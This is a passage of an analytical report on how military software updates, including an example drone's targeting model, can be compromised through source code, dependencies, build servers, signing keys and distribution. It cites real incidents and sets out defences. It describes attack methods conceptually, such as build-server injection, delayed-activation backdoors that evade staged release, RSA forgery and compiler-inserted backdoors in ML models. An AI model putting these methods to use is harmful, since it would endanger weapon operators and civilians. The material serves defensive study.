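The memo is evidence that safeguards were missing, not that anyone broke in. If nobody records what users do and nobody can verify the software, an intruder who altered the network's data would leave little for investigators to find. The danger was not purely theoretical, because by the end of that month Anduril was promoting the network's performance in an exercise in which soldiers fired 26 live artillery missions.

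### Three infections

Security tests show what a friendly team can do with permission. Malicious software has also infected military computers outside such tests, including in three well-known cases between 2008 and 2011.

In 2008 someone plugged an infected USB drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The drive carried Agent.btz, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), which spread through classified and unclassified systems of US Central Command. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, disclosed the breach in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010. He blamed a foreign intelligence agency and called it the most significant breach of US military computers up to that time. The worm opened a route through which data could reach servers under foreign control. Lynn did not say in the article how much data left, if any, or describe any effect on a weapon.

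Like Stuxnet, the worm crossed into a network kept separate from the internet. GAO later warned that USB devices and compact discs could carry an attack into isolated weapons too.

Conficker, a worm that infected millions of ordinary Windows computers, got into the French navy's internal network in January 2009. In October 2008, Microsoft had released an update that fixed the flaw the worm exploited. The navy cut connections to stop the worm from spreading, and a spokesman said it had disrupted communications but destroyed no information. The French press reported that some of the navy's Rafale fighters could not take off because their crews were unable to download flight plans. There is no public evidence that the worm entered the aircraft. If the press reports are right, it grounded them by interrupting their supply of mission data, without altering their software.

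In the third case, the magazine *Wired* reported in October 2011 that malware had infected the cockpits at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada from which crews flew Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan and other war zones. According to *Wired*, the malware recorded the pilots' keystrokes and kept returning after technicians removed it. A few days later, the Air Force said it had found a program for stealing login details, not a keystroke recorder, on portable hard drives and on a support network separate from the system that flies the drones. It also said the malware was not designed to send out data or video or to corrupt files, and that pilots had remained in safe control of the drones.

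The two accounts differ most importantly on how close the malware came to the flight controls. The Air Force knew its network best but had a reason to play the incident down, while *Wired* relied largely on unnamed sources. Both accounts say the crews kept flying missions, and neither describes a strike caused by the malware or a drone controlled by anyone else.

All three infections breached software integrity. Only the 2008 worm has been publicly attributed to a foreign intelligence service. Conficker did not specifically target the French navy, and the Air Force described the Creech malware as a nuisance. A skilled attacker who chose a military target could probably get at least as far as malware that nobody had designed for one. But changing how a drone recognises tanks would require detailed knowledge of that drone, whereas malware that copies itself or steals passwords works on almost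 any Windows computer.

### From access to altered behaviour

Most of this evidence concerns access. The tests that GAO reviewed show that getting into a system is often easy, and several teams were also able to change or delete data. But to make the example drone attack the wrong vehicles, an intruder at the ground station would still have to produce an altered model that passes for the approved one and get the drone to accept it despite the signature check. The published examples concern passwords, terminals and networks, and none describes a team replacing a targeting model and measuring what the weapon then did.

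Selection may distort the record in either direction. GAO picked memorable examples from the test reports, so they do not show that a typical weapon can be compromised in a day. It also looked at weapons still in development, whose makers may have repaired the flaws before the weapons entered service. But its finding about nearly all major programmes covers every programme that underwent operational testing. Programmes that avoid testing do not appear in the results. Test officials told GAO that before about 2014 programme offices tried to avoid cybersecurity assessments, arguing that nobody had set them any cybersecurity requirements. The Pentagon did not know whether the untested weapons were better or worse than the tested ones.

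Almost all the detailed evidence comes from the United States, because its auditors and test office publish their findings. This does not show that American weapons are less secure than others, since a country that publishes nothing may have the same flaws or worse ones.

Secrecy also keeps information from the people responsible for the weapons. The Pentagon usually classifies vulnerabilities in weapons already in service as top secret or higher, and even officials who searched for such vulnerabilities could not share specific ones with other programmes. GAO found that if someone attacked a weapon, the intelligence agencies would not give the details to that weapon's own programme office. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since a published flaw would help the next attacker, but it could keep even engineers working on a similar weapon from learning of a real case of tampering.

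None of these tests and infections is a case of tampered software making a weapon's AI choose the wrong targets. The same is true of the Viasat attack, the hacking of a service that supplied firmware for Russian drones, and the explosives hidden in pagers and drone goggles. It is not publicly known whether such a case has occurred elsewhere.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that such tampering has never happened. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% estimate that it has happened somewhere, and thinks any case would have had a 25% chance of becoming public. Finding no public case should then lower the estimate only to about 16%. These numbers are invented, but the estimate will change little whenever most cases would stay secret.

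Even a well-documented strike on the wrong target would not prove that someone had tampered with the weapon's software. Investigators would have to recover the software from a weapon that may have destroyed itself and show that tampering caused the error. The armed force that owned the weapon would then have to publish the result, and so tell its enemies that the tampering had worked.

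## How compromised updates reach systems in service

Engineers write an update's source code, add components from outside, build the program, sign it, distribute it and install it. An attacker who alters the update before the manufacturer signs it does not have to defeat the example drone's signature check. The earlier an attacker makes a change, the more checks it will pass as genuine. However, an engineer may notice or overwrite an early change before release.

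### Source code

Someone who can edit the source code can change anything the code controls, from weapon release to radio encryption. Hashes and signatures won't expose the change, so the main safeguard at this step is to have a second engineer review each change before it goes in. Review catches clumsy sabotage, but a deliberate flaw disguised as a mistake can get through.

In open-source projects the only reviewer may be one unpaid volunteer, as was the case with XZ Utils, a small Linux component, before it was taken over. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years doing useful work on the project, while other accounts, probably part of the same operation, pressed the overworked maintainer to share control. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers through their remote-login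 service.

Reading the public source code would not have been enough to find the XZ Utils backdoor. Jia Tan had disguised the harmful code as test data and put the instructions that activated it only in the downloadable release archive, which Linux distributions use to build their own copies. The archive's signature was valid because Jia Tan was by then an authorised maintainer.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks later while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than usual. It had reached test editions of the widely used Linux distributions Debian and Fedora, but not the stable editions that most of their users run. Distributions hold new versions back mainly to catch ordinary bugs, but here the delay also kept a backdoor off a very large number of servers.

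### Outside components and tools

If a drone manufacturer's build system automatically fetches the newest version of a software component, whoever controls that component can put code into the drone without working for the manufacturer.

The same applies to tools that never become part of the product, as an attack on AI software showed in March 2026. LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program switch between language models from different companies. A criminal group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download packages. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the group had first compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's build system installed the altered scanner automatically. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI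 Compromise* describes how the attackers then used credentials stolen from that system to publish the malicious versions.

A list of the components inside LiteLLM would not have mentioned Trivy, because the scanner only inspected the product. Requesting an older version of Trivy's build-system component by its label would not have helped much either, because the attackers had redirected 76 of the 77 version labels to malicious code, according to Akamai. A project that accepted only a file with a known hash would have rejected the malicious code.

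Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, had discovered an earlier theft by 1 March but took several days to replace its credentials. Aqua thinks the attackers may have used a credential that still worked to steal the new ones, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). Researchers at the security company Aikido believe that TeamPCP used a program that erased computers if they were in Iran. If so, criminals already use location triggers like the one an attacker might hide in a drone.

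The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but they stole passwords and access keys from machines that installed them. The security company CloudSEK later estimated that the attack had exposed more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build systems. *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies*, a blog post by paddo (2026), lists the French defence company Thales among the organisations named in press reports. This is weak evidence of a military compromise. CloudSEK reconstructed the exposure from data the attackers had left in public and said its figures needed independent verification. Even a confirmed theft of keys from Thales would not show that anyone had used them to alter a product, and there is no public evidence that anyone did.

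LiteLLM's repairs did not keep attackers out for long. Arghire reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that in October 2026 hackers used stolen login tokens both to submit malicious packages and to approve them. A rule that someone must approve each release gives little protection if the attacker can log in as the approver. States also compromise open-source software. DiMolfetta reports in *Amazon uncovers broad North Korean hacking campaign against open-source software* (2026) that Amazon has linked one North Korean group to four such compromises since 2025.

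### Build and release

An intruder on the build server can put a backdoor into the finished program while leaving the stored source code clean, so a review of that code would not find it. Russian spies did this to Orion, SolarWinds' software for managing computer networks. They installed a program on the build server that waited for an Orion build to start, replaced one source file with an altered version, and put the original back afterwards.

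SolarWinds then signed the result and distributed it between March and June 2020. The company told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed it. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, which made it harder to connect with the update. The spies exploited it at only a small fraction of those customers, including nine US federal agencies. The security company FireEye exposed the operation in December 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network. Comparing the update with a second build from a separate machine, as reproducible builds allow, could have revealed the change much sooner.

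Sources disagree about how far the spies got into military systems. Paulus lists Pentagon systems among those they reached, but one of the articles Paulus cites for this reports that US Cyber Command had found no evidence of compromised Pentagon networks. The Energy Department said that at its agency overseeing the nuclear stockpile, the malicious software affected only business systems.

Many projects automate every step from source code to publication, and a weakness in any step can let an attacker publish a compromised update. Ultralytics is a widely used package for training and running models that detect objects in pictures, so the example drone's manufacturer might use it. In December 2024 an attacker exploited an automated job that processed changes suggested by strangers. The job ran commands hidden in a suggestion, and the project's normal release process then published two versions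 containing a program that mined cryptocurrency. The malicious code did not appear in the public source code. Ultralytics removed those versions, but within days the attacker published two more, using a publishing token that the project had failed to revoke.

Users soon noticed the cryptocurrency miner because it used a lot of processing power. A less conspicuous program installed the same way could have altered models during training or stolen them. No public evidence suggests that the attacker tried either.

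In May 2026, without stealing a maintainer's password, TeamPCP also took over the release process of TanStack, a collection of components for building websites. TanStack's own system published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages with valid certificates of origin, according to Journal du Net's *Supply chain attack*. The malware spread to a developer's machine at the French AI company Mistral and from there into Mistral's packages for programmers, which stayed compromised for just over three hours. In one of the two libraries that carried the packages, the malware could not run because a necessary file was missing.

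### Signing keys

Before signing a file, a manufacturer can check who submitted it and whether it came from the approved build. After that, the drone relies on the signature. An intruder who gets the signing system to sign one altered file may not need to steal the secret key.

The TanStack malware also reached two OpenAI employees' devices and copied some credentials from code repositories that held certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. The company found no unauthorised changes to its software but decided to replace the certificates, as The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) reports. Mac users had to update their OpenAI apps because, from 12 June 2026, macOS would block new downloads and launches of apps signed with the old certificate. OpenAI had already replaced its Mac certificate in April, after the automated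 process that signed those apps downloaded a component that North Korean hackers had altered.

The example drone's manufacturer would find this harder because it would have to tell every drone to stop trusting the old key, and a drone in a forward depot might not connect for months. If the drones accept a message signed only with the old key, a thief who has that key can tell them to trust the thief's own key instead. Manufacturers can prepare by keeping a second key offline, used only to replace the first. Otherwise a technician may have to visit each drone.

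### Distribution and the attack on "1001"

A drone that checks signatures properly will reject an altered file from a hijacked update server. The intruder can still withhold updates or send an old version that has a valid signature and a known flaw. Engineers can block the second attack by making the drone reject any version older than its current one. They can't stop the intruder from withholding updates, but they can make the drone warn its operator when one is overdue.

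In July 2025, attackers reached a system that distributes drone firmware for Russian forces. The volunteer group Russian Hackers for the Front produces the firmware, called "1001", which adapts commercial drones from the Chinese company DJI for military use. According to Shakirov, in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, it lifts limits on height and distance, lets the drones fly without GPS and turns off the signal that identifies them to detection equipment. The group does not publish the firmware, apparently to keep it from civilians and Ukrainians. Service centres install it from special laptops, called terminals, which receive new versions from the group's servers. This helps keep the firmware secret but makes every installation depend on those servers.

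The attackers got into the servers, displayed a false message on the terminals and shut the servers down. The developers called the risk of malicious code in the firmware "extremely low", as The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reported, but told operators to disconnect their terminals as a precaution. Shakirov adds that the developers later confirmed that nobody had changed the firmware installed in the week before the attack.

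Comparing the firmware was the right check, but outsiders cannot verify the result, and the developers had an interest in reassuring soldiers. Checking one week's installations would also miss an earlier change. Still, the attackers announced themselves with a message on every screen, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had hidden a backdoor and wanted it to last.

The service probably operated on a large scale, though all the figures come from the group. The group claimed to have modified more than 90,000 drones by August 2024, 200,000 by March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May. DroneXL (2024) reports that experts such as Samuel Bendett doubted the first figure. Shakirov considers the claims plausible, because the group had more than 400 service centres and each would need to modify only one or two drones a day.

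On those figures, the halt delayed about 500 to 560 drones a day. A ten-day stoppage would delay about 5,000, although the centres could work faster afterwards and soldiers could use other modified firmware. Drones that already had "1001" installed could keep flying without the servers. The attackers reduced the supply of drones without altering the software on any drone, and part of that reduction came from the order to disconnect the terminals.

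Nobody had claimed responsibility when Shakirov wrote, but he thought a Ukrainian intelligence agency was a reasonable guess. An attack in February 2024 had a similar aim but targeted COS Project, a volunteer effort that makes firmware for drone controllers and monitors. According to Kyiv Post, Ukrainian military intelligence said that it had disabled "friend or foe" identification servers and that Russian forces had lost access to their drones. Shakirov describes a smaller disruption, in which users could not update their controllers because attackers had apparently flooded the project's servers with traffic. Flooding a server blocks access to it but does not alter the software it holds.

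### Installation and the Viasat attack

The last step depends on which files and commands the device will accept. The attack on Viasat's satellite modems on 24 February 2022 involved this step, but published accounts disagree about whether the attackers used an update.

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) traced the break-in to a badly configured VPN, a gateway through which staff reach a network remotely. The attackers then moved to the part of the network that manages customers' modems and sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote important data in the modems' memory and cut the modems off from the network. Viasat said it had no evidence that anyone had tampered with its firmware files or misused its normal update process.

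In *AcidRain*, Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen questioned whether ordinary commands could do so much damage. They found a program that erases the memory of modems and routers, and proposed that the attackers had pushed it to the modems through the management system. They called this a supply-chain attack. The company replied that their analysis was consistent with its own, since the attackers had used a legitimate command to run the program. It still rejected the supply-chain label, according to The Hacker News (2022).

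The company's security chief, Mark Colaluca, gave more details at a conference in August 2023. As reported in The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, the attackers delivered the program from a server that normally sent software updates to the modems. CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* describes the server only as a computer system used to communicate with the modems.

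Much of this disagreement is about wording. If the attackers sent their own program over a channel that also carried updates, the company could truthfully say that its firmware files were untouched, and Paulus could reasonably speak of a hijacked update. It remains unclear whether the attackers used any part of the standard update process. "Misused management system" is the safer description, because both sides accept it. Valentino, writing for *Aerospace America* nine months after the attack, found no agreed public account of it. In 2023 the company still did not know how the attackers had first got into the VPN.

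The attack disabled 40,000 to 45,000 modems. Viasat first said that a factory reset would restore them, but it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because replacing a modem was often quicker. A second attack flooded the network with requests, so modems that had dropped off could not reconnect. Ukrainian officials spoke of a "huge loss in communications". The military effect is harder to judge because Ukrainian forces also had satellite links from Starlink.

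Signing the firmware would not have stopped an attacker who could run any program through a management command. The modems would also have needed to check each program before running it, and the network would have needed to verify every command, including those from inside the network. For the example drone, a command such as "erase and restart" therefore needs as much protection as an update.

### Installing at once or waiting

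An army that refuses updates for fear of tampering leaves known flaws open, and attackers can study a published fix to learn what it repairs. The Conficker worm reached the French navy through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed.

Installing every update as soon as it arrives is also risky, even when the supplier is honest. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to Windows computers that ran its security software. The rules made the software look for a 21st item of data when it had received only 20, and the computers crashed. A fault in CrowdStrike's checking program had let the rules through. The company withdrew them after 78 minutes, but many of the 8.5 million affected machines crashed again whenever they started, and technicians had to repair them by hand.

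Some customers had chosen to stay a version or two behind, but this did not protect them because the setting covered only the main program, not the detection rules. An army would leave a similar gap if it tested new control code for its drones but loaded mission data and target lists automatically.

A reliable update can take a long time to arrive. The Pentagon's test office found that the F-35's latest software upgrade, TR-3, was "predominately unusable" for most of 2025 because of instability, missing capability and newly discovered faults, according to Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades 'Stagnated' as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026). Installing it everywhere would have spread those problems, but holding it back left pilots without the improvements it was supposed to bring.

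### Staged release and testing

Staged release reduces the risk of an update by sending it to a small group first. An army with 1,000 drones could update ten, then 100 more, then the rest, and stop at the first sign of trouble. If the update makes one drone in five fail at start-up, the chance that at least one of the first ten will fail is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If it makes only one in 100 fail, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 10% in the first ten drones and about 67% in the first 110.

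A staged release would have worked well against the CrowdStrike error, which crashed computers almost immediately. If the company had started with 1% of the machines, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for its detection rules after the incident.

An attacker can get past a staged release by delaying the backdoor's activation until every system has the update. If the backdoor is set to activate on a date next year, the first 110 drones will work normally and the army will update the other 890. The SolarWinds backdoor would probably have passed a staged release too, since it was inactive at first and then spied without disrupting anything.

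A minimum waiting period before installing updates helps against attacks that are discovered quickly. Someone who accepted only components at least a week old would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026 and the altered Mistral packages, because their owners removed them within hours. The rule would have failed against XZ Utils, whose backdoor went unnoticed for about five weeks, and against SolarWinds, where discovery took almost nine months. It also works only if someone else finds the problem during the waiting period. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, raised the alarm about LiteLLM after the malicious code disrupted his computer. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, and attackers could try to disguise a malicious update as one.

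The army can use the waiting period for its own tests. Engineers can install the update on a few drones on an isolated network and record every attempted connection. They can also run the old and new models on the same pictures and examine each case where their outputs differ. If the outputs differ on 200 pictures out of 10,000, and most of the 200 show one type of vehicle, the engineers can ask the manufacturer why. This comparison can reveal a change in everyday behaviour that would not show up in a single accuracy score. It will miss a backdoor if none of the pictures contain its trigger.

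Drones also need a way to restore earlier software if a bad update gets through. Keeping the previous version on board makes this quick, but it conflicts with the rule that a drone should reject old software. One compromise is to allow a return only to the last approved version, and only when a technician is physically present. In wartime, commanders might also keep half the fleet one version behind, so that a single bad update cannot disable every drone. That half would, however, keep flying with flaws the manufacturer has already fixed.

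### Updates as a lever

None of these precautions helps if the supplier stops sending updates. In March 2025, the US suspension of military aid left the radar jammers on Ukraine's F-16s without software updates, although nobody had altered their software. *U.S. freezes F-16 technical support for Ukraine* (Boianivska, 2025) summarises an analysis by David Axe of *Forbes*, who thought the jammers could become obsolete as Russia changed its radar frequencies.

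Reprogramming the jammers is specialised work. When a US Air Force squadron prepared them in 2024, it had to learn a system that the United States did not have in its inventory. It relied on data from Denmark and Norway and sent staff to a partner country's laboratory to develop and test the new files, according to Aronson in *Dominate the spectrum*. The squadron's director said the team had worked out the system in two weeks.

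The suspension was short. By May 2025 Washington had approved a $310.5 million package of training, parts and upgrades for the aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Taps Boneyard Jets to Keep Ukraine's F-16s Flying*. No public evidence shows that the missed updates led to the loss of a Ukrainian aircraft, and a pause of days would matter only if Russia changed its frequencies in that time. But later that year the White House threatened to withhold further aid unless Ukraine accepted a peace deal, and Euromaidan Press' *Will Trump stop Ukraine's F-16s from jamming Russian radars?* warned of a second, longer suspension.

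Ukraine's French Mirage 2000 fighters were a partial alternative because their jammers do not depend on American programming, but it had only a handful of them. It was unclear whether Ukraine or a European air force could take over the work on the F-16s. A company that hosts a language model for an army has even more direct control, since it can replace or withdraw the model on its own servers. The buyer of the example drone could reduce its dependence by obtaining the tools, documentation and legal right to prepare mission data itself. It would then have to protect those tools as carefully as the manufacturer protects its build server, because anyone who broke into them could alter the drone's targets.

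## Checking who made the software and how it was built

A valid signature on an update for the example drone shows who approved the file, but the file could still be harmful. To learn more, the army has to check how the manufacturer guards its signing keys and how it built the file.

### What a signature covers

A signature protects only the data the manufacturer signs. If the manufacturer signs the program file alone, an attacker can deliver a genuine file meant for a different drone model, or an old version with a known flaw. Engineers prevent this by signing a short description that contains the file's hash, the version number, the drone model and an expiry date. The drone also records the highest version number it has installed, using a counter that can only go up, so that it can recognise old versions.

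The expiry date shows when an update is overdue. If each description is valid for 30 days, the manufacturer has to issue a new one at least that often. The drone needs a reliable clock to check the date, because an enemy who feeds it a false GPS time could make an expired description look current.

Signature checks don't help if the attacker has the manufacturer's secret key. The Stuxnet sabotage software installed files with valid signatures on Windows computers, using keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies, Realtek and JMicron. Manufacturers can keep a key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key. An intruder may still get the module to sign something, so the manufacturer also needs a record of every signature. If the module has made 41 signatures and the manufacturer has released 40 updates, someone has signed an extra file.

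### Requiring several keys

The drone could instead require signatures from two of three key holders, such as the manufacturer, the army's software office and an independent laboratory. If each key has an independent 5% chance of theft, the chance that an attacker holds at least two is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

If an attacker had a 5% chance of stealing each signing key, independently of the others, a system that relied on a single key would have a 5% chance of being compromised. Requiring signatures from all three keyholders would lower that to about 0.01%, but then one missing key would block every update. If each keyholder independently had a 5% chance of being unable to sign in an emergency, requiring all three signatures would block an update about 14% of the time, while requiring two would block it about 0.7% of the time.

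These figures hold only if the thefts are independent, and they may not be. The holders may use the same brand of security module or employ the same contractor to run their computers. If there is a 1% chance of a single intrusion that yields all three keys, the total risk rises to about 1.7%, and most of that risk comes from the shared weakness.

Attackers can also deceive the key holders. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign each large transfer. The hackers altered the web page that displayed the transfer, so the signers unknowingly approved the theft with their own keys. Three holders of the drone's keys could make the same mistake if they all relied on the manufacturer's description of an update. They add more protection if each examines the update file separately, with different tools.

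### The 2026 advances against 1024-bit RSA

An attacker who can split an RSA key's public number into its two primes can calculate the secret key without stealing it. Researchers keep splitting larger numbers. In 2020 a French and American team split a number 829 bits (binary digits) long. The work would have taken one processor core 2,700 years, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020).

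That record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. Lu used a known method, but AI coding agents helped adapt open-source software to graphics processors (GPUs). Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the computing at about 4,900 GPU-days and $414,000 over roughly two weeks. Lu estimates that sieving, the longest stage, cost about a tenth of what it would have with the best previously public methods.

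The running time of this method, the general number field sieve, grows roughly in proportion to:

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

N is the number to be split. By this formula, breaking a 1024-bit key takes about 80 times as much work as splitting RSA-260, or a little over $30 million at Lu's costs. Breaking a 2048-bit key takes about 90 billion times as much work as splitting RSA-260. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out practical limits such as memory, but by these estimates a state could break a 1024-bit key and would still be far from able to break a 2048-bit one.

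Forging a signature can take less work than finding the key. With the small key from the first section, the signatures of 2 and 3 are 29 and 9. Multiplying them and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 30, which is a valid signature of 6, although the key holder never signed 6. Manufacturers prevent this with padding, extra data that they add to the hash before signing it.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria turned the same weakness into a practical attack on 1024-bit RSA keys used without padding. Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that the attack took the equivalent of about 1,380 years on one processor core, while factoring the key would take 500,000 to a million. The attacker first needs temporary access to a device that will sign unpadded data. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing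 power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* lists hardware security modules and code-signing systems among the equipment that can use unpadded RSA. A manufacturer that discovers an intruder in such a module should also replace the key, because the intruder may have collected enough signatures to forge more later. The attack needs billions of requests, so a manufacturer that counts signatures should notice it.

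In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with researchers from the same two institutions, extended the attack to some padded signatures. Fixed padding no longer adds protection if the attacker controls about half of the signed block or more. An ordinary signature with fixed padding seems not to meet that condition, because a 256-bit hash fills only a quarter of a 1024-bit block. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), reports a 1,600-fold improvement on the best earlier attack.

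The agents also found a cheaper way to split many keys of the same size together, which cuts the average cost of each additional 1024-bit key by a factor of 30. This matters more for weapons because a state could spread the cost over the keys of many different products. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

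### Equipment that outlives its keys

US standards stopped allowing 1024-bit RSA for new signatures after 2013, so the main worry is equipment designed before then. No public list shows which weapons still rely on such keys. Designers often put the manufacturer's public key and the code that checks signatures in memory that no update can change. This prevents both attackers and the army from replacing the key. Eurasia Review's *The NSA's Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* argues that a purchase made in 2026 can therefore limit a country's security well into the next decade.

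If the example drone had a 1024-bit key in permanent memory, a state that calculated the secret key could sign any update for the whole fleet, but it would still have to get the update onto the drones. The army could make that harder by having the ground station check a second, stronger signature before loading any update. That would stop an attacker on the update server, but not a technician who connects a laptop directly to the drone.

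The National Security Agency (NSA) warned about this kind of equipment on 2 December 2026. Its main concern was that quantum computers could break RSA keys of any practical length if engineers manage to build large enough ones. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency told owners of national security systems, which include weapons, to list every signature they rely on and give priority to quantum-resistant firmware signatures. Owners should plan to replace hardware where necessary. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that they should isolate and monitor systems that nobody can upgrade.

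The security of the replacement algorithms is also somewhat uncertain. The NSA requires a signature method called ML-DSA, and two days before the warning Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind it. Independent cryptographers concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the standard. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, they encouraged designers to combine methods with different mathematical foundations. The drone could require two signatures on each update, one from ML-DSA and one from a method that relies only on hashes. Breaking one method would then not be enough to forge an update.

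AI companies have also privately told the US government of discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. Officials see no immediate, widespread threat but have not named the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. An army that cannot tell whether its own signatures are affected has good reason to buy equipment that lets it replace them.

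### Rebuilding the program to check it

A reproducible build can reveal a change that an intruder made during the build, which even an unbreakable signature would not. The manufacturer publishes or shares the source code, the exact versions of its tools and the build instructions, and a second organisation builds the program on its own machines. If the two files have the same hash, an intruder on one build server did not alter the result.

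Two ordinary builds of the same source code rarely match, even when nobody has interfered. Many tools write the current time into the file, so two builds a minute apart have different hashes. Others process files in whatever order the disk returns them, or include the name of the folder where the engineer worked. Engineers have to remove each of these differences, for example by using the date of the last source change instead of the current time. Volunteers at Debian, a widely used version of Linux, have done this for most of its packages.

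To rebuild a weapon's software, the second builder needs the source code, which manufacturers often guard as a trade secret. An army could ask for it in the contract and have a government laboratory rebuild the software. The laboratory would have to start from the reviewed source, because if it started from a release archive that someone had already altered, as in the XZ Utils case, both builds would contain the backdoor and their hashes would match.

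### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Both builds can also contain the same backdoor if they use the same compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. In the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler can insert a backdoor that appears in no source code:

1. An attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the Unix login program and inserts a secret password into it.
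2. The attacker adds more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into it.
3. The attacker compiles this altered source and installs the resulting compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but whenever someone compiles the compiler's source, the installed compiler puts both additions back. Thompson concluded that no amount of source-code checking protects a user from untrusted tools. He had first read of the possibility in a US Air Force study of Multics, an earlier operating system.

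In a simpler attack of this kind in 2015, someone circulated altered copies of Xcode, Apple's tool for writing apps. Developers who used them unknowingly released apps that contained malicious code. The altered tool did not reproduce itself, so developers could fix their apps by rebuilding them with a genuine copy of Xcode.

David Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published a test for Thompson's backdoor in 2005 and proved formally in a 2009 dissertation that it works under stated assumptions. The test is called diverse double-compiling. It needs the suspect compiler A, its source code S and a different compiler T:

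1. The tester compiles S with A. The result should be identical to A, which confirms that the process is repeatable.
2. The tester compiles S with T and gets a new compiler, B. The files A and B look different, because T chooses different instructions. If nobody has tampered with them, they behave alike, because both come from S.
3. The tester compiles S with B and gets C.
4. The tester compares C with A. Two compilers that behave alike should turn S into the same file, so C should match A bit for bit.

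If A contains Thompson's backdoor, C will not match A. The compiler T did not put the backdoor into B, so B cannot put it into C.

T only needs to compile S correctly and be free of any backdoor that affects this particular test. The tester also needs the real source and settings, a compiler that gives the same output every time, and a computer that does not falsify the comparison. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source for backdoors. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a date stored in the compiled file.

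Wheeler used the test on several real compilers, including the widely used GCC, and it detected a Lisp compiler that another researcher, Wolfgang Goerigk, had deliberately corrupted. The army may find the test harder to apply to the drone, because some specialised processors have only one compiler, made by the chip's vendor, which leaves no second compiler to serve as T.

The drone's manufacturer also uses a compiler to convert the trained model into a form that suits the drone's processor. *ImpNet* (Clifford et al., 2022) showed that such a compiler can add a backdoor that is absent from the training data and the original weights, so inspecting the weights before conversion would miss it.

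### Signed build records

An army without the source code can ask the manufacturer for signed records of how it made the program. In a system called in-toto, the manufacturer first signs a plan that names each step and the people or machines allowed to carry it out. Whoever carries out a step then signs a record of the hashes of the files that went in and came out. If the file that went into the build has a different hash from the file approved in review, someone changed the file in between.

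SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades the records. At build level 1 a record exists, but anyone could have forged it. At level 2 a dedicated build service signs the record, so developers cannot simply write it themselves. At level 3 the service isolates each build from the others and keeps the signing key away from the commands the build runs, so an intruder who controls one build cannot sign false records.

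An accurate record can still describe a malicious build. The malicious TanStack packages had valid certificates of origin because TanStack's own system had built them. Buyers have to compare the record with what they expected, such as an approved source version and two named reviewers. If the attacker has met those conditions, the record will not reveal the tampering, although it will help investigators trace it.

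### Lists of components

A bill of materials lists the components in a product, usually with each one's supplier, name and version. It is most useful after someone discovers a flaw in a component. When researchers disclosed a serious vulnerability in the logging component Log4j in December 2021, many organisations did not know which of their products contained it. An army with a complete list could have searched it for Log4j and found the affected systems within minutes.

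Paulus notes that armed forces often do not know all the software products they use, and wants suppliers to disclose the components in their products and whether attackers can exploit the known flaws in them. Knowing which flaws are exploitable saves work, because a product may contain a flawed component but never run the flawed part.

The lists can be very long. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examined 48 open-source projects commonly used to build and run AI. The projects required 11,508 packages in all, with about 392 million lines of code. An engineer who spent one hour on each package would need more than five working years.

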